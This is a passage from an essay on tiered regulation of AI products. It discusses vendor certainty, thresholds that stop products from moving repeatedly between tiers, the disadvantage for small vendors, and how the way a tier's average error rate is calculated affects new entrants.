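Companies also want to know their duties in advance. A hybrid gives a new product in the high tier as much certainty as an ordinary tier does, since the product starts with known duties that can only get lighter. The scheme adds uncertainty for products in the low tier. Publishing K, the cut-off and the audit method would let vendors calculate which duties apply to them.

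Systems rated near the cut-off could still move repeatedly between tiers. In the example, one extra error after 20,000 decisions raises the estimate by 0.25. A regulator could require an estimate below 2.5 to leave the high tier and one above 3.5 to return. Reversing a decision would then take at least four more errors than expected. Fixed review dates, like the EU's six-month wait for reassessments, would also help.

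The hardest objection to answer seems to be that hybrids favour large companies. A vendor whose product makes a million decisions a year can collect 20,000 decisions in about a week. The vendor of an equally safe product that makes 5,000 a year needs four years, and must meet the full duties in the meantime. Insurers accept the same imbalance among employers because a small employer's record is less informative, but a newcomer may not be able to afford four years of extra costs.

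Shared test sets would reduce the gap, because a small vendor could run 20,000 test cases as quickly as a large one. A regulator could also charge small companies less for audits, as the FDA does for device reviews.

A hybrid could also give new systems a worse starting point. Suppose five systems in a tier make 2 errors per 10,000 decisions and five make 8, for an average of 5. If the five safer systems leave the tier and the regulator recalculates the average from the rest, it rises to 8. A new system that makes only 1 error per 10,000 would then need 50,000 audited decisions, instead of 20,000, to bring its estimate down to 3. The regulator can avoid this by calculating the average from all systems with the same use, including those that have left the tier.
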